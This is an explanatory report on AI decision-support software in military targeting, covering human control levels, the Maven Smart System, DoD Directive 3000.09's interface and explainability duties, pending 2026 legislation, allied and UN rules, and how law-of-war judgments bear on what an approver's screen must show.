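# Explanations and Interfaces for AI Decision Support in Military Targeting

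## How AI proposes targets and where a person decides

Military targeting is the process of deciding what to attack and by what means. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) notes that armed forces have used computers in targeting for decades, at first for fixed calculations such as how far an aircraft can fly on the fuel it carries. Newer programs, which learn from large amounts of data, search drone video and satellite images for vehicles, buildings and people, propose some of them as targets, and rank the aircraft or guns that could hit them.

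This kind of software is a decision support system, which informs, ranks or recommends but does not itself apply force. Anything it suggests attacking is a proposed target until a human accepts it. The operator is the person who uses the system, and the human-machine interface is the set of screens, alerts and controls the operator uses to monitor and direct it.

Military leaders insist that people stay in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes him at the start of a study of these systems. Whether a final decision reflects real judgment depends on the person's time and training, and on what the software shows and explains.

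### The steps of targeting

American doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, which covers targets that planners already know about and schedule in advance, from dynamic targeting, which covers targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Planned targets go through the same steps on the day of the attack, to check the planners' earlier decisions.

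Finding starts when a sensor detects something. Staff then decide whether it is a potential target, something to discard or enter on the no-strike list, or an unknown that needs another look. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to this step, because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, now do the initial screening.

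Fixing a target means identifying it and locating it precisely. Staff point more sensors at it and estimate how long it will stay open to attack. Software helps by matching reports from different sensors, and some programs also infer what cameras cannot show. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe systems that use a person's contacts to predict whether they have links to a terrorist organization, or how senior they are in it. Staff then track the target to keep it in view. If the sensors lose it, staff fix it again and perhaps have to find it again.

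Most of the judgment falls in the step that the manual calls "target". Staff assess whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law of war and the rules of engagement permit the attack, and whether any other restriction applies. They estimate collateral damage, the harm that an attack would do to civilians and civilian property. They then work out several ways of attacking and recommend one. Someone selects an option, and someone with the authority to do so approves the engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this step can take a long time because it has so many requirements. A machine's recommendation also saves the most labor here. Nadibaidze and colleagues list uses for AI throughout the step: assessing whether a target is lawful, predicting what a given weapon would do to it, and recommending a weapon based on its effectiveness and the likely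 harm to civilians.

Engaging means sending the order, carrying out the strike and monitoring it. Assessing means reviewing the result and, if necessary, recommending another attack. Software also carries the order to the firing unit and stores the damage reports.

The steps in this sequence can overlap. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go through nearly all of them with, in the manual's words, "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process." Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. By the time a proposed target reaches the person who approves the strike, other people and programs have already settled what the object is and where it is, and the approver mostly has to rely on their conclusions.

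### Decision support systems and weapon systems

Unlike a weapon system, a decision support system does not apply force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the relevant US directive reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, similarly explains that a system is not autonomous as such if it uses machine learning to detect a target and identify its type but then presents the result to an operator who decides whether to attack.

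*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, disputes this boundary. It argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike is already selecting and engaging targets in the directive's own sense, so the law should treat it as a weapon whether or not it sits inside a munition. The argument is strongest for software that runs with no person in the loop, which its proponents expect soon, and weaker for a system whose every proposal waits for a human decision. But the exemption for decision support rests entirely on what that human does. If the human approves proposals by reflex, the system is still labeled decision support, but the reason for exempting it no longer holds.

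### Five levels of human control

People can share target selection with a program in several ways. The most widely used list of these ways in this area comes from Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts concerned with military robots. He wrote it in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) for the states that discuss autonomous weapons under a UN convention. He adapted it from engineering research on how people supervise machines. Older scales in that field include Sheridan's ten-level ranking, which Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) cite in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*.

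| Level | Who does what | Human role | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Unaided selection | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Choice | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | Approval | Unacceptable |
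| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to stop the attack | Veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks it | None | Unacceptable |

A person may choose among a machine's proposed targets, approve them or veto them. If the person does nothing, the target is attacked under a veto, but not under choice or approval. Sharkey argues that this default undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. He gives the example of the US Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the war in Iraq. The danger of relying on a veto must also depend on the time allowed, since a person can check a target more carefully in ten minutes than in ten seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) leave out the time limit when they restate level 4, the veto role, as a program that attacks under the supervision of a human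 who can override it.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a simple example of human approval, from a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, a US Army base in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they judged that the program was right, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

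Sharkey objects to this arrangement on psychological grounds. People reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate, and the slow way is easily disrupted by stress or time pressure. Fast reasoning suppresses doubt, favors whatever someone has just suggested, and ignores missing evidence. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle who looks like a fighter, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. When a computer makes a suggestion to someone reasoning this way, the likely result is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

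Sharkey's experimental evidence is a study by the engineer M. L. Cummings of an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. This is good evidence that approval can be dangerous, but ruling it out altogether would require showing that no better screen, longer pause or different training could fix the problem. Asking operators to choose from a ranked list can lead to the same problem. Sharkey warns that such a list tempts people to take the top item, and an operator who always does so is in effect approving the computer's recommendation.

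### What an operator of Maven Smart System sees and does

The US military's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, and the data company Palantir is its main software supplier. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) calls it "an AI-based decision-support system." Much of what is publicly known about its screens comes from official demonstrations and company documents, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* brings together.

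The system first combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. In 2024, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. The operator sees the data as layers on a map, along with the locations of friendly forces and civilian populations, and can switch kinds of data on and off. Computer-vision models search the live video and satellite feeds and label possible targets, each shown on the screen in a yellow box.

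The operator then turns an object on the map into a detection in a workflow. "Left click, right click, left click," said Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as he demonstrated this step in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the rest of the demonstration. The system proposes courses of action and helps identify the best aircraft or weapon for the job. The operator compares the candidates by time to strike, distance and fuel, selects one, orders the strike and watches its effects through the same sensors. Stanley said staff used to need eight or nine separate systems for this.

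A single session can include more than one of Sharkey's roles. The operator approves or rejects a label that a program has put on an object, then chooses among ranked means of attacking it, and the software sends the resulting request up the chain of command for someone else to approve. Probasco found that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that developed the system through a series of exercises, noticed one algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and that operators disabled algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. Their skepticism came from watching the software perform, which gives some support to those who put experience and training ahead of explanation.

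In those exercises, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," but it gives figures only for speed and staffing, not for how often an operator caught a wrong label. Official demonstrations are also limited as evidence. A former senior defense official described Stanley's demonstration to DefenseScoop as an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out much of what the system does.

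On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved purchase with a place in the defense budget, so the decision gives the software stable funding. Feinberg wrote that the decision would also bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. Every US combatant command was already using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September.

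Other armed forces have similar software. According to press reports from the war in Gaza, Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings as targets, and its Lavender system marks people as suspected militants. Volunteers began Ukraine's Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites and acoustic sensors with reports that civilians send through chatbots.

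### Approving without being able to judge

An explanation is information about why a system produced a particular output. Suppose a system labels a truck "rocket launcher". The label is the output. An explanation would tell the operator what in the image led to that label, perhaps the long tubes on the truck bed, and the operator could then check whether they might be drainpipes. The fact that the model learned from thousands of satellite images is not an explanation in this sense, because it applies to every label the system produces.

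An explanation duty is a legal, official or moral obligation to give a particular person a particular explanation. Armed forces already have such duties between people. In deliberate targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff have planners explain to the commander why they chose their targets before the commander approves, rejects or amends the list. The units that will carry out the attack also receive the reasoning that linked each target to its intended effect. When software takes over part of the work that planners used to explain, somebody has to decide whether it also takes over the duty to explain it.

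If nothing replaces the planner's explanation, a person can approve a strike without being able to judge it. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe this worry as people becoming "rubber stamps". The US delegation acknowledged the danger in a statement to the UN group on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh. It said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force." The delegation added that automation can be a way of putting human judgment into effect, so the US position is not an argument against using machines.

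In Maven's public demonstrations, the candidate aircraft come with figures for distance and fuel, which an operator can check and dispute, but the yellow box marking a potential target comes only with a label. The operational version may well show more, but an approver who has only the label can do little except trust it or reassess the raw imagery from scratch.

Explanations alone would not give a person meaningful control. Sharkey's conditions for such control include full awareness of the target area, active thought, enough time to deliberate and a means of calling off the attack, but not an explanation of the program's reasons. An explanation could help with awareness and perhaps prompt some thought, but reading it takes time, which these systems are supposed to save.

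## What military directives require of interfaces and explanations

The main US rules on what a weapon must show its operator are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced a 2012 version. It applies to every part of the department, including the military services and combatant commands, when it designs, buys, tests or uses weapons with autonomous functions. Officers and officials must follow the directive, but because it is an internal order rather than a statute, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

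The central rule, paragraph 1.2.a, requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The department does not define "appropriate". According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's setting. Interface designers have to look to the subparagraphs for requirements specific enough to implement.

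### Three duties for the interface

Paragraph 1.2.a(3) deals with the human-machine interface. It has to:

- be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by making clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take
- give "transparent feedback on system status"
- provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions

These duties concern status and control. Suppose again that a program has labeled a truck "rocket launcher". The screen shows a box around the truck, the words "tracking, awaiting operator approval", a green light showing that the sensors work, and a button that turns the recognition software off. This screen would meet all three duties, because a trained operator would know what the machine was doing, what it would do next and how to stop it. But the operator would not know why the program had labeled the truck a rocket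 launcher.

The paragraph can also be read more generously, as calling for explanations. Its stated purpose is for operators "to make informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets," and a lawyer might argue that nobody can make an informed decision about a proposed target without some account of why the software proposed it. The words "such as" before the example about dividing up actions also show that the drafters did not mean it to be complete. A designer could fairly rely on this argument to justify the cost of putting reasons on the screen. It would be much harder to use it to reject a screen without reasons, because the drafters went on to list what they thought the purpose required and included nothing about reasons.

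The list reflects the directive's aim of reducing failures that lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The obvious case is a weapon that departs from its instructions because of a coding error, jamming or a decoy. Status displays and off switches are sensible protection against such failures.

An operator who approves a strike on a mislabeled truck causes a different kind of accident. The weapon hits the truck the operator intended, but the operator was wrong about what the truck was. The directive partly addresses this by listing "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure and by including excessive collateral damage in its definition of an unintended engagement. But a status display would do little to prevent the operator's mistake.

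### Who has to be able to explain what

Paragraph 1.2.a(2)(c) requires the technology and data behind a weapon to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel." As worded, this requirement is much weaker than a duty to explain recommendations, though it can look like one.

The requirement covers technologies and data sources, not individual outputs. An engineer could satisfy it by describing the images used to train a recognition model, without explaining why the model gave a particular truck its label.

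The "relevant personnel" also need not include the operator. The next subparagraph refers to "operators" and "trained operators", so the drafters could have used those words here but chose a broader term. An engineer in the program office, a tester or an auditor would qualify. The department could comply by employing people who understand the system thoroughly but never work with live targets.

The paragraph also requires the technology to be explainable *by* relevant personnel, which, read literally, makes them the ones who give the explanation. It does not identify the recipient, who could be a commander deciding whether to use the system, a lawyer reviewing it, or an investigator after a bad strike. This may just be loose drafting, but a duty to explain needs a giver, a recipient and something to explain, and the paragraph fully specifies none of them.

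The opening words of paragraph 1.2.a(2) help designers by scaling the requirement to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorized parties. A system that helps aim at trucks in an empty desert can therefore meet a lower standard than one that helps aim at trucks in a city.

The directive also incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020. One of them, "Traceable", calls for relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", supported by auditable methods, data sources and design documents. This is again general knowledge of the system, but the principle covers all of the department's AI capabilities, not only its weapons, so it also applies to software that only recommends. The directive makes two offices, the under secretary for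 research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer, responsible for turning the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Someone writing a specification can ask those offices what "Traceable" means for a targeting screen.

For operators, the department relies mainly on training. Each service must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and procedures. It must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how the autonomy works and where it fails, including when an enemy is trying to fool it. An operator trained this way should know that a recognition model does worse in snow, but nothing in the directive ensures that the operator will learn which features of a particular image produced the label. Those who put reliability and training ahead of explanation can reasonably cite the directive as official support,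 since it covers testing and training in far more detail than the reasons for a system's outputs.

### Checks before fielding

Section 4 of the directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

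At the first review, the officials verify that the design includes what commanders and operators will need to exercise appropriate judgment, and that both the weapon's logic for selecting and engaging targets and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second, they must verify that the interfaces, training, doctrine and system capabilities "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment and compliance with the law of war. They also confirm that the interface fulfills the three duties about understandability, status and control, that the use of AI will be consistent with the ethical principles, and that someone will monitor the fielded system for changes in its environment, its data inputs and the way people use it.

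The word "demonstrated" is the directive's strongest support for an advocate of explanations. A reviewer could ask to see operators use the actual screen on a mix of correct and incorrect targets. If the operators caught the incorrect ones only when the screen gave reasons, the reviewer would have good grounds to require them. However, no check mentions explainability by name. It is covered only by the general reference to the ethical principles, and a determined program office could satisfy that with documentation.

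The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The reviews also do not apply to weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator, so the strictest examination of the interface mostly covers weapons whose operators do not decide on each target. The services must still meet the three interface requirements for the exempt weapons, but no senior panel verifies that they have.

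### Which systems the directive covers

The department classifies weapons by who selects the target. Autonomous weapons select and engage targets by themselves. They include operator-supervised systems, which let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Semi-autonomous weapons are intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

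A person who can veto an attack is supervising an autonomous weapon, while a person who chooses among proposed targets is using a semi-autonomous one. A person who approves a single proposed target also seems to be using a semi-autonomous weapon, provided that accepting a program's selection counts as selecting the target.

A weapon's category depends partly on the rules for using it. Just Security's article on definitions gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's CEO said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. A change of policy could move the drone to another category and change its operator's job, perhaps without any change to the interface.

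The article also shows how the semi-autonomous category can weaken the link between a person's judgment and the strike. A "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as one formation of tanks, not a type of tank. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, because the commander approved an attack on a formation and the drones would now be deciding which nearby tanks had belonged to it.

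The directive's most important provision for decision support is its exclusion of "systems that are not weapon systems." Yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons that find and identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritize the ones selected. The same function can therefore be covered or excluded, depending on whether it is part of a weapon system. If the sight of an armored vehicle highlights a truck for the gunner, the sight is part of a weapon, and its display must meet the interface requirements. If a program at headquarters highlights the same truck on a map, and a staff officer passes the location to an artillery unit, the program may not have to meet any of them.

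A lawyer could argue that the directive covers the headquarters program. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel needed to make them self-sufficient, and targeting software could perhaps count as related equipment. The argument is weak for a program like Maven Smart System, because it serves many kinds of weapons and the artillery would work without it. On the more natural reading, the directive does not cover such software, which is still subject to the law of war and the general AI principles but not to any specific rule about its screens.

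This gap now affects a great deal of targeting. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer about the war with Iran. According to the declaration, a government version of the chatbot Grok contributed to work in Maven Smart System that sent more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, an average of about one target every three minutes.

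### The order to rewrite the directive

Two orders in 2026 changed the directive's policy setting. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum promoting an "AI-first" fighting force, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* recounts. He also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful military uses. The AI company Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected its proposed contract safeguards, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The contract order removes limits that a supplier might otherwise have set, which makes the department's own policies more important, though it does not address what a screen must show.

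The second order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), concerned those policies directly. President Donald Trump signed it on June 5. It requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. Its general aim is to speed up the use of AI, and Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes an instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which CSIS describes as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. This requirement again concerns status and control. A commander could monitor the results of strikes and change the software afterward without knowing why it had recommended any of them.

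A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth, as DefenseScoop reported in *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of how the changes might endanger American troops, and warned that an enemy could deliberately trigger accidents in systems fielded too hastily. Among more than half a dozen questions, he asked how the new version would guard against the risks of relying on targeting recommendations from decision support systems, which the existing directive probably does not cover. He requested answers by June 26.

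The directive defines weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it sets out how to get permission to build and field them. It does not require a human operator to be in the loop. A defense official told NOTUS that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official may have been describing practice, since there are no public reports that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that selects and engages targets on its own. The official also said that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. If so, the operator has a strong interest in knowing what the tool's recommendations are based on.

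Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of the previous update in 2022, was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had written the current version to adapt to new technology, and he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by passing a law to protect the human role.

The 90 days ended on September 3, but by early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued a new version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo with dates for setting up a four-star headquarters for drones and robots, including January 7 for nominating its commander. The milestones it reports do not include a revised directive. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

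### Whether targeting software should count as a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who made the CSIS case for treating targeting software as a weapon, want the rewritten directive to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. They reason that the department already defines autonomy by what the human does rather than by what the machine is made of.

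Their definition is too narrow to plainly cover the software that people use for decision support today, because a program that proposes a target and waits for an answer does not engage anything without further human intervention. Bondar and Mande's next sentence includes any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction." That would cover the model that labeled the truck, but it is too broad, because it might also cover a program that forecasts the weather for the strike, or one that schedules deliveries of ammunition.

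The broader version would also have less practical effect than the word "weapon" suggests. A program that makes recommendations would have to meet the three interface duties and the testing requirements, and undergo a legal review. It would not automatically need senior approval, because a program that needs a person to decide on every proposal would most likely count as semi-autonomous. It would not have to give the operator reasons for its recommendations either, since the directive does not require them even for weapons. These rules were written mainly to keep weapons from running out of control.

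Just Security's article on definitions does not address the CSIS proposal by name, but it argues for a more cautious alternative, updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. It accepts that they fit poorly with AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders, and it suggests that the Pentagon specify which systems belong in which category, depending on how units use them. It also agrees with CSIS that a policy centered on individual weapon systems will come under pressure if autonomy comes to lie in a network of connected platforms.

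### The 2027 defense bill

Congress has considered another way to close the gap: writing rules for decision support without calling it a weapon. The rules would go in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the latest annual defense policy bill.

The House version would order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09, or issue new guidelines, to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the text lists operational planning, target development, engagement recommendation and weaponeering (choosing a weapon to achieve a given effect). Maven Smart System performs these tasks. This wording fits the problem better than the CSIS definition because it covers software based on its influence over a human decision.

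Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the measure would be a "big change". Conventional planning involves many specialists, who check one another's work as they go. A program may consider the same factors, Clark said, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supported oversight by Congress but did not want controls to make the military miss opportunities. He worried about whether officials would loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved.

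The House provision, section 1524, would let the Pentagon decide most of the policy's substance. According to Just Security's survey of the bills, the updated policy would have to address human responsibility, auditability, traceability, testing, training and human intervention, along with categories of systems and limits on the use of each. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, complained that the House draft updated the policies without strengthening human control over autonomous weapons.

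The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote more detailed rules. Section 1647 of its version covers both autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." According to the survey, this means they can supervise the use of force, step in and stop it, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the weapon's operational context. Personnel would also be trained in how to question, override or disengage an AI system's outputs.

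Two provisions in the Senate text come close to requiring explanations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The monitoring data would only have to show what the system is doing. The records would capture something about why, but a system could comply by storing them for investigators without showing them to the operator.

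The records could still help operators. Once engineers have built a system to log which images and reports contributed to a proposed target, they can show part of that log to the approver with little extra work. How much this would help depends on what counts as "logic". The log could list the rules applied by a program that follows written rules, but for a neural network it might be a long series of numbers that no approver could use.

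Some of the separate bills that senators introduced before the committee met would have given operators a more active role. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that systems pass uncertain or anomalous outputs to a human for additional review. Senator Adam Schiff proposed that operators assess outputs for compliance with American and international law. An operator could hardly do that from a label alone, so Schiff's wording implies a need for supporting information but does not specify any. Just Security finds that nearly all the bills require some form of human control, but none states how much time, information or independence the human needs. It also questions whether someone who approves only the final output, without looking at the underlying data and assumptions, has meaningful control.

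A law would also limit how the Pentagon could rewrite the directive, because a new directive could not undo what Congress had enacted. Senator Mark Kelly sponsored an amendment that Small Wars Journal describes as writing Directive 3000.09 into law, and the committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. In July, members of both parties introduced a separate House bill to put human oversight of AI weapons into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

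These provisions come from the versions of the NDAA that the House and the Senate committee approved in the summer. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both. The House released its own version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two were not yet identical. Negotiators can change or remove any of the provisions, and none binds the Pentagon unless it becomes law.

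### NATO, Britain and the UN talks

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in its 2021 AI strategy. One of them, "Explainability and Traceability", calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. It also mentions verification and validation by NATO or individual members. The text does not specify who should receive explanations, and much of it concerns review of the system rather than its use in the field. The principles are a political commitment among allies, so a member that fielded a targeting program without explanations would face questions from its partners but no legal penalty from NATO.

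Britain's Ministry of Defence published principles for AI in 2022. Its "Understanding" principle requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", and that designers build in the means for them to do so. The American wording differs in that it does not refer to outputs. A British developer who can explain how a model works in general, but cannot help anyone understand a particular label, meets only part of the requirement. The ministry acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully. For those, it requires that people be able to audit the system or its outputs to a level that satisfies whoever is formally accountable, who might be a senior officer far from the operator.

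In November 2024 the ministry turned these principles into instructions with *JSP 936*, a policy on dependable AI. Joint Service Publications (JSPs) set rules that apply across the armed forces. The first part of *JSP 936* is mandatory for the ministry's staff, though like the American directive it is internal policy rather than legislation. The policy covers all AI in defense, from programs that only recommend targets to those that steer missiles, so Britain does not have the American gap in scope.

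The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. A group of government experts has since been negotiating elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security notes that in 2025 states were still working on a draft and disagreeing about definitions. The group scheduled its final sessions for 2026, ahead of the convention's Review Conference in November. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

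The draft under discussion in 2025 would require human judgment and control, suited to the context, over weapons that identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention. A treaty with that scope would not cover software that leaves the decision on each attack to a person, even if that person knew little or nothing about the reasons for a recommendation.

| Rule | Who owes what | To whom | Does it bind? |
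|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, interface duties | Designers of weapon systems owe an understandable display, status feedback and clear controls | Trained operators | Yes, within the Pentagon, which can change it |
| Directive 3000.09, "explainable" clause | Designers of weapon systems owe technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can explain | Not stated | Yes, within the Pentagon, which can change it |
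| Senate bill, summer version | The Pentagon would owe monitoring data, and records of target selection | Controllers, for the monitoring data; not stated for the records | Only if enacted |
| House bill, summer version | The Pentagon would owe a policy that covers software recommending the use of force | Not stated | Only if enacted |
| NATO principle | NATO and its members owe understandable and transparent AI | Not stated | Politically, not legally |
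| British principles and *JSP 936* | The ministry owes systems and outputs that people can understand | "Relevant individuals" | Yes, within the ministry |
| UN draft, 2025 | States would owe human judgment and control over autonomous weapons | Other states | No |

Of these texts, the British one is the best model for a specification because it covers outputs and applies to decision support. An American program office could adopt similar wording in a contract without waiting for Congress or a new directive. The office would then have to decide what an approver needs to understand about a proposed target, which even the British principle does not specify.

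## Which questions an explanation must answer, and for whom

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, sets out the judgments a person must make before an attack. A designer deciding what to show an approver can start by working out what information each judgment needs. The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and its forces follow the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which has similar rules on most of these points.

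### Distinction and doubt

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time."

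A correct label does more to satisfy these tests for some objects than for others. A rocket launcher is military by nature, so identifying it correctly is most of what the tests require. A house that a program labels "command post" is a military objective only because of how someone is using it, and that use can end. The approver therefore needs to know who used the house and when anyone last saw them there. Timing also matters for people, because civilians lose their protection under Article 51 only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities." Old evidence may describe someone the law protects again.

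The Protocol also has two rules about doubt. Article 50 requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether the person is one. A narrower rule in Article 52 covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, soldiers must presume that it is not.

The American position has moved closer to these rules. The 2015 DoD manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), part of a series published by the Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at West Point. Under the new text, quoted in another article in the series, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military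 objectives. A footnote qualifies the presumption, according to a third article.

None of these texts specifies how much doubt is too much, so an approver who sees "80 percent" beside a label cannot look up whether that is enough. Under these texts, a person or building counts as civilian until the evidence shows otherwise. A screen that displays only the evidence for a label makes doubt hard to notice, so the approver also needs to see any evidence against it, such as an earlier image of the same truck delivering drainpipes.

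The American wording leaves open whether a label alone counts as information that "indicates" a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejects that idea, stating in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that users must never rely on a program's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment and must cross-check it against all other reasonably available intelligence.

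### Proportionality

An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so nobody can calculate how many lives a destroyed launcher is worth.

Software can help with the civilian-harm side of a proportionality assessment. The ICRC notes that some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and that commanders treat the estimate as one source among several. Military advantage is harder to compute because it depends on the commander's plans and changes as the battle does. Scott Sullivan, a West Point professor, writes in Articles of War's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that, in Germany's view, "no abstract calculations" of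 military advantage are possible.

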